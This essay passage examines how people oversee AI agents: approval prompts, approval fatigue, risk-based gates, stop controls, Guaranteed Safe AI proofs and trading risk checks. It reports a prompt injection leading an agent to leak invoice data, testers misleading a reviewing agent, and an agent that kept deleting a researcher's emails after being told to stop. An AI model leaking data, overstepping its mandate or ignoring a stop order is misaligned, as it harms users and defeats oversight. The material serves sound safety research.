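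Thirty seconds is a realistic time for a careful decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026), 80 volunteers approved or rejected an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the detailed invoice data into a file. It then asks to send that file, "report.csv", to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

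Each participant used one of four kinds of approval prompt for 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
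| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped participants reject unsafe requests, but it also doubled the time they needed. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, although the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They had more reason to be suspicious than most users do, because half of the requests were unsafe.

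### Approval fatigue

In everyday use, nearly all requests are harmless, and people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, but they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

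In a more direct test, Anthropic replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated judge blocked 89.0% of the same commands and missed only 6 of the 143 that testers rejected. Requiring approval from both the judge and the tester would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%.

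Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so developers might take more care with their own projects. But surveys of developers suggest similar behavior. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Respondents who knew of security incidents or risky practices did so more often, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make users check actions closely.

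In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged or mishandled files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a prompt may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

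Many users turn off approval prompts because there are so many of them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for individual and team subscribers. Trębacz and colleagues report that of the 720 Codex actions in OpenAI's snapshot that went to the reviewing agent, only three ended with a question to the user. If each approval took 30 seconds, a user would spend six hours on 720 of them and a minute and a half on three. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewing agent is "not a guarantee of security", because testers found ways to mislead it.

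### Approving by risk

A system can ask a person to approve only the risky actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For the payments assistant, the system might block changes to the bank password, allow mailbox searches and ask the user to approve transfers.

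Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| How decisions were made | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
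|---|---|---|---|
| Participant approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model allows some actions, participant decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so it caused none of the failures in the second group. In the third group, participants could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

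Participants had nothing real at stake in this simulation, and some may have been happy with an unrequested $12 insurance policy. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. Still, the result suggests that a rule protects users better when it settles the question in advance, as "Never share bank records" does, because it then works even when the user is tired.

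*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could reverse the action. The prompt for deleting a file that has a backup would then differ from the prompt for deleting the only copy.

### Supervising with a power to stop

A person can also let the agent work freely and step in when something goes wrong. *measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They are evidently still paying attention, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt in time.

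The exposure formula applies here too, with c as the time a person needs to notice a problem and press stop. If that takes 30 seconds and the agent acts every 5 seconds, it takes six more actions. Someone who supervises several agents will often take longer. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. If a person checks each session every ten minutes, an agent acting at the same rate could take 120 actions between checks. The engineer returns to approving each action when the work affects other teams.

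The stop button must also work without the agent's cooperation. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued after being told to stop. A typed instruction is only more input for the model, so a reliable stop control ends the agent's process, cancels its queued actions and withdraws its access to accounts. Stopping the agent this way may still leave work half done, such as a database with only some of its records moved, so the system also needs a way to restore a consistent state.

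A car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels while the driver reacts. If a driver needs three seconds to take over, the stopping formula with a 50-metre view and brakes of 8 m/s² gives a top safe speed of 47 km/h. At higher speeds, the car needs a check that can brake without the driver.

### What each arrangement can promise

The table compares the three ways of involving a person for the same 200-step task. It assumes that each approval takes 30 seconds. For approval by risk, it also assumes that 7.2% of actions need approval, the share that left the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot.

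| Arrangement | Person's time | What the system can guarantee | What depends on the person or the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 100 minutes | No action runs without approval | Whether the person recognises a dangerous request |
| Approve by risk | About 7 minutes | No action on the "ask" list runs without approval | Whether the list covers every dangerous action, and whether the person recognises those it does cover |
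| Supervise and stop | About 17 minutes of watching | No new action starts after the stop | How much damage the agent does before the person reacts |

The guarantees in the first two rows hold only if the agent executes exactly what the user approved. Suppose the user approves an email with an attachment called "report.csv", and the agent replaces the file's contents before sending the email. The file name in the approval prompt is still correct, but the approval no longer applies to what the agent sends. The gate designed by Hossain and colleagues therefore ties each approval to the exact action the user reviewed and requires a new check if its details change.

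## Can high speed and strong guarantees be combined?

A slower check is not necessarily a stronger one. The safety filter on the electric motor drive is backed by a mathematical proof and always finishes its check within 28.04 microseconds, whereas a person can spend half a minute reviewing an agent's email and still approve a leak. Researchers disagree about how many other agents could have a check as good as the motor drive's.

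### The argument for yes

The argument has three premises:

1. Engineers can do the hard work before the agent acts.
2. The check that runs alongside the agent can then be simple.
3. A simple check is fast.

All three hold for the motor drive, whose engineers solved the filter's optimisation problem in advance. The assistant's daily transfer cap needs even less preparation because someone only has to choose the limit.

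Work done in advance is less useful when the agent meets situations nobody prepared for. The robot that discovered obstacles in an unfamiliar building had to adapt its shield as it went, which took up to a few seconds per step. A fast, provably safe gate may also block harmless behaviour. When a rule tolerates some risk, no shield of the usual kind can leave every safe policy unchanged.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

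*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of argument to advanced AI in general. It defines guaranteed safe systems as those with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts, and grades each part by how much safety it would provide.

| Part | Purpose | Example for a car | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions change the world | The car's equations of motion and the speeds pedestrians can reach | 0: no model | 5: no model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
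| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The car never hits anyone | 0: no specification | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Determines how well the system meets the specification in the model | A proof that the car always brakes in time | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A language model that interprets a written policy reaches only level 2 for the specification, and handwritten formal rules for limited properties reach level 3. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least establishes how much of the system's behaviour remains untested.

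The verifier must approve the AI's output before it affects the world, but the AI can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be much simpler than the agent, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They also expect each new system to take less work to verify, because engineers can reuse good specifications and verification methods once they exist, whereas thorough testing has to start again each time.

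Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that an untrusted AI supply the proof itself. Hardware would run a program or carry out an action only with a valid proof that it meets the specification. This would not require trusting the AI, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false statement. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker.

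This design makes the gate fast, but it can slow the agent down. Suppose a language model writes a 500-token proof for each action, at 0.02 seconds per token. The agent then needs ten extra seconds per action, even if the gate checks the proof in a millisecond. In the formula N(a + c), this design moves time from c to a. It works better when one proof covers many actions, as when engineers verify a gate's program code in advance.

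A proof about a model also becomes less informative over a long task if the model contains errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps, 95% for 50 and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying the system for a limited time and moving it to a safe state unless it passes verification again. Dividing 1,000 steps into 100 stretches of ten still gives 37% overall, unless a monitor detects the model's errors between stretches early enough for a backup controller to take over.

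### Risk checks in electronic trading

Stock markets already use simple gates on very fast agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) describes trading programs that place more than 1,000 orders per second. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, without any check beforehand.

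The SEC calculates that a faulty program placing 1,000 orders per second would place 120,000 orders if no one noticed the fault for two minutes. If each order were for 300 shares at $20, they would be worth $720 million. This is the exposure formula r · c with a very large r. A person watching a screen could not react quickly enough to keep the amount small.

The SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), the checks must be reasonably designed to reject:

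- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size is outside set limits, including over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer may not trade.

Suppose the broker in the SEC's example sets a $10 million limit for the customer. Each order is worth $6,000, so the gate allows 1,666 orders and blocks the rest. The faulty program reaches the limit in less than 1.7 seconds. The gate needs only one multiplication, one addition and one comparison per order, and even if it handles orders one at a time, it has a millisecond for each, which is ample. Firms that compete over microseconds will still notice any added delay, but because the rule covers every broker with market access, none can legally gain an advantage by skipping the checks.

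Knight Capital, a large US broker, lacked such a gate. On 1 August 2012, after a faulty software update, its system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 per second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. In its 2013 order against the firm, the SEC found that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades and relied on people to notice a problem.

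The rule was already in effect when this happened, so legally requiring a gate was not enough. A working gate on that account could have prevented most of the loss without anyone needing to know why the software was misbehaving.

Checking orders against an exposure limit doesn't show whether a trade is sensible, or whether a series of small orders is meant to mislead other traders. The rule therefore also requires that surveillance staff receive reports immediately after trades. The check also doesn't show why prices are moving. On 6 May 2010, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. During such a fall, a gate can reject an order priced far from the current quote, but the quote itself may be wrong.

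### Wrong or missing specifications

The trading gate's specification is a dollar amount. Reasonable behavior is much harder to specify. Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, but that engineers find it very difficult to turn that expectation into requirements for a machine.

A specification can also be precise and still leave a gap. The assistant's cap allows €1,000 per recipient per day, so a thief with ten bank accounts could take €10,000 a day without breaking it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simple stand-in for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system searches for ways around it. The trading rule closes the corresponding gap by requiring limits on totals as well as on single orders.

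Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that engineers don't have to formalise everything people value. They can instead mark the states that the system must not enter, or require only that a backup controller can always recover. This works well for the car, which can stay safe by always being able to stop, but less well for an assistant that sends emails, because no backup controller can recall an email once it is sent.

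### Models of open environments

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises two objections. One is that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for formal verification. Ammann agrees that guarantees about large networks are out of reach, but the objection doesn't apply to a gate that checks only the network's output.

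The other, more serious objection comes from Hatfield-Dodds, who argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then convince people that the model matches the world. Leahy and colleagues argue that this is difficult because nobody can model parts of an environment that nobody has anticipated. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot whose learned model predicts that a promising new shortcut is safe, although the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has more data.

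Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A forecast of "below 50 degrees" can be true even though it doesn't give the temperature. Engineers can similarly model an unpredictable pedestrian by including every movement the pedestrian might make. If the car is safe for all of them, it is safe for whichever one the pedestrian makes. But if the model allows for anyone on the pavement jumping into the road at any moment, the car may hardly be able to drive past people, which would make it useless even though the proof is correct.

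The two sides also disagree about monitoring. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if developers really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful then, because it can test some of the assumptions behind the guarantee, such as how hard a car can brake.

However, the monitor has to detect the problem early enough. The car can measure how well it brakes only by braking. If it first brakes ten metres from a wet crossing, the monitor detects the problem too late for the car to stop. Gentle test braking earlier in the journey could help, but only if somebody has anticipated wet roads.

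Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because other people can then examine and challenge the assumptions, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

### Checks that need context

Some checks are slow because they have to interpret new information. Before the assistant emails a report, a judge may have to read the report, the user's instructions and the earlier steps. Nobody could have done this work in advance, because the report didn't exist. Such a judge can take more than a second and still make mistakes.

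Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for this kind of formal guarantee and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. The approach fits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed areas like these to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary.

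Designers can avoid a slow check by using a simpler one, but they get a weaker guarantee, as a dispute about DNA shows. In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that machines that make DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that they had only meant that the machine should make nothing except sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board. But in the same paper they also wanted AI systems to produce only biochemical designs that were provably safe for humans, which would take far more than a list.

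With a list of approved sequences, the experts do the slow work beforehand, and the gate only has to look up each sequence. The check is fast, and it never allows an unlisted sequence if nobody can bypass it. But it also blocks every harmless sequence that the board hasn't considered, so a laboratory with a new therapy has to wait for the board to review it.

Ammann suggests assessing unfamiliar sequences by having a computer test whether any protein in a virus could help the virus enter a human cell. If one could, the gate would block the sequence. This avoids simulating a whole human body, but Ammann acknowledges that the test is too hard for current technology and would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The test also covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a toxin would need a separate check.

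### What cheap proofs changed in 2026

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro listed four steps towards software that carries its own proof. They considered two of them really hard: writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics. AI has now made proofs much easier to produce, which removes one of the main practical objections to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

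An open problem in mathematics already has a specification, because mathematicians agree on its statement, and that statement doesn't depend on how roads, banks or people behave. Once people have confirmed that the formal version expresses the same problem, a proof checker can determine whether a proposed proof solves it. For the payments assistant, somebody first has to decide what to prove. An AI could correctly prove that the gate enforces the cap of €1,000 per recipient, but the thief could still steal more than that by splitting the money across ten accounts.

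World models have a similar limitation. A proof can show that the car stops in time if its tyres grip well enough, but somebody still has to measure the grip.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government research programme, Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme funds tools that help people write and examine both.

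Proofs that are easy to produce can help with that work too. A designer could ask whether the per-recipient cap also limits the assistant's total spending to €1,000 a day. An AI could answer with a counterexample, such as two payments of €600 to different people. The designer would then have to decide whether this is a problem. The method finds consequences nobody noticed, but only when someone asks the right question.

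For machines with known equations of motion, search that takes little compute could also produce more runtime checks that are fast. Ammann describes how an AI can learn a barrier function, which engineers often struggle to find, and how a small, trusted program can then verify it. If the verification succeeds, the filter can use the function at runtime without repeating the search.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But for any NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A result of this kind may therefore slow an AI's search for some proofs without slowing the gate that checks them.

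Software is likely to benefit first, because its behaviour follows from definitions that people wrote. Engineers have proved the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, and it held up when testers attacked it persistently on real systems, including a helicopter. In the past, such proofs took enormous effort, which grew quickly with program size. Even models of software are incomplete, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

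The British programme has changed course accordingly. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gates. By 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely and made cybersecurity the initial focus. The programme also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA (2025), the agency that funds the programme, explained that these tools are no longer mainly for controlling physical systems.

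### Questions that measurement could settle

Hatfield-Dodds calls Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and wants a demonstration. Another commenter on Ammann's reply thinks this is unfair, because the main paper was less than a year old at the time and funded projects were under way. The British programme runs until the end of 2027, so more evidence should follow.

Experiments could answer several of the disputed questions:

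| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Does proof checking keep agents fast? | Measure the time per safe completion, including the time the agent spends writing proofs and retrying |
| Do monitors detect errors in the world model early enough? | Introduce faults that the designers don't know about, and count how often the backup controller prevents harm |
| Does AI help people write better specifications? | Remove important conditions from working specifications, and count how many the reviewers find with and without AI |
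| How much valuable work can these methods cover? | Take a broad sample of real tasks, and have independent teams try to specify and verify them |

The last question, from a commenter, is what share of economically valuable work allows this kind of verification. The answer could change the debate considerably, because a method that covers 60% of the work agents do should have a different role in safety policy from one that covers 2%.

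The tests would have to include the failures as well as the finished systems. Soteria's developers, for example, had to correct some of its rules while auditing their results. A team that reports only its final specification leaves out its earlier mistakes, which are the best available evidence of how often specifications go wrong.

### Which guarantee is worth having

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the measurements. Suppose that in one year, criminals send the payments assistant 100 forged invoices for €80 each and try once to make it transfer €50,000. A company can choose between two gates. One limits total payments to €1,000 a day. The other is a judge that misses 10% of fraudulent payments, whatever their size.

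| Gate | Average loss from forged invoices | Average loss from the large transfer | Total average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | €8,000 | €0 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Judge | €800 | €5,000 | €5,800 | €58,000 |
| Both | €800 | €0 | €800 | €8,000 |

The table assumes that the forged invoices arrive on different days and that the criminals don't split the large transfer. The average loss is lower with the judge, but a small company that can't survive losing €50,000 may reasonably prefer the daily limit. Even after measuring the frequencies and the miss rate, the company would still have to decide how much it should pay to avoid a rare disaster.

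In this case the company can use both the fast gate and the slow judge, because the assistant can wait for both checks. The main drawbacks are the judge's delay and the legitimate payments that either check blocks. A car approaching a pedestrian can't wait for a slow judge, so its fast gate must protect the pedestrian alone. The car's designers must decide how much speed to give up for caution.

A stricter list for the DNA machine protects better against misuse but delays more useful therapies for patients. The choice is how many delays to accept in order to prevent one dangerous sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to set such risk limits through collective deliberation, because a system's risks also affect people who did not build it.
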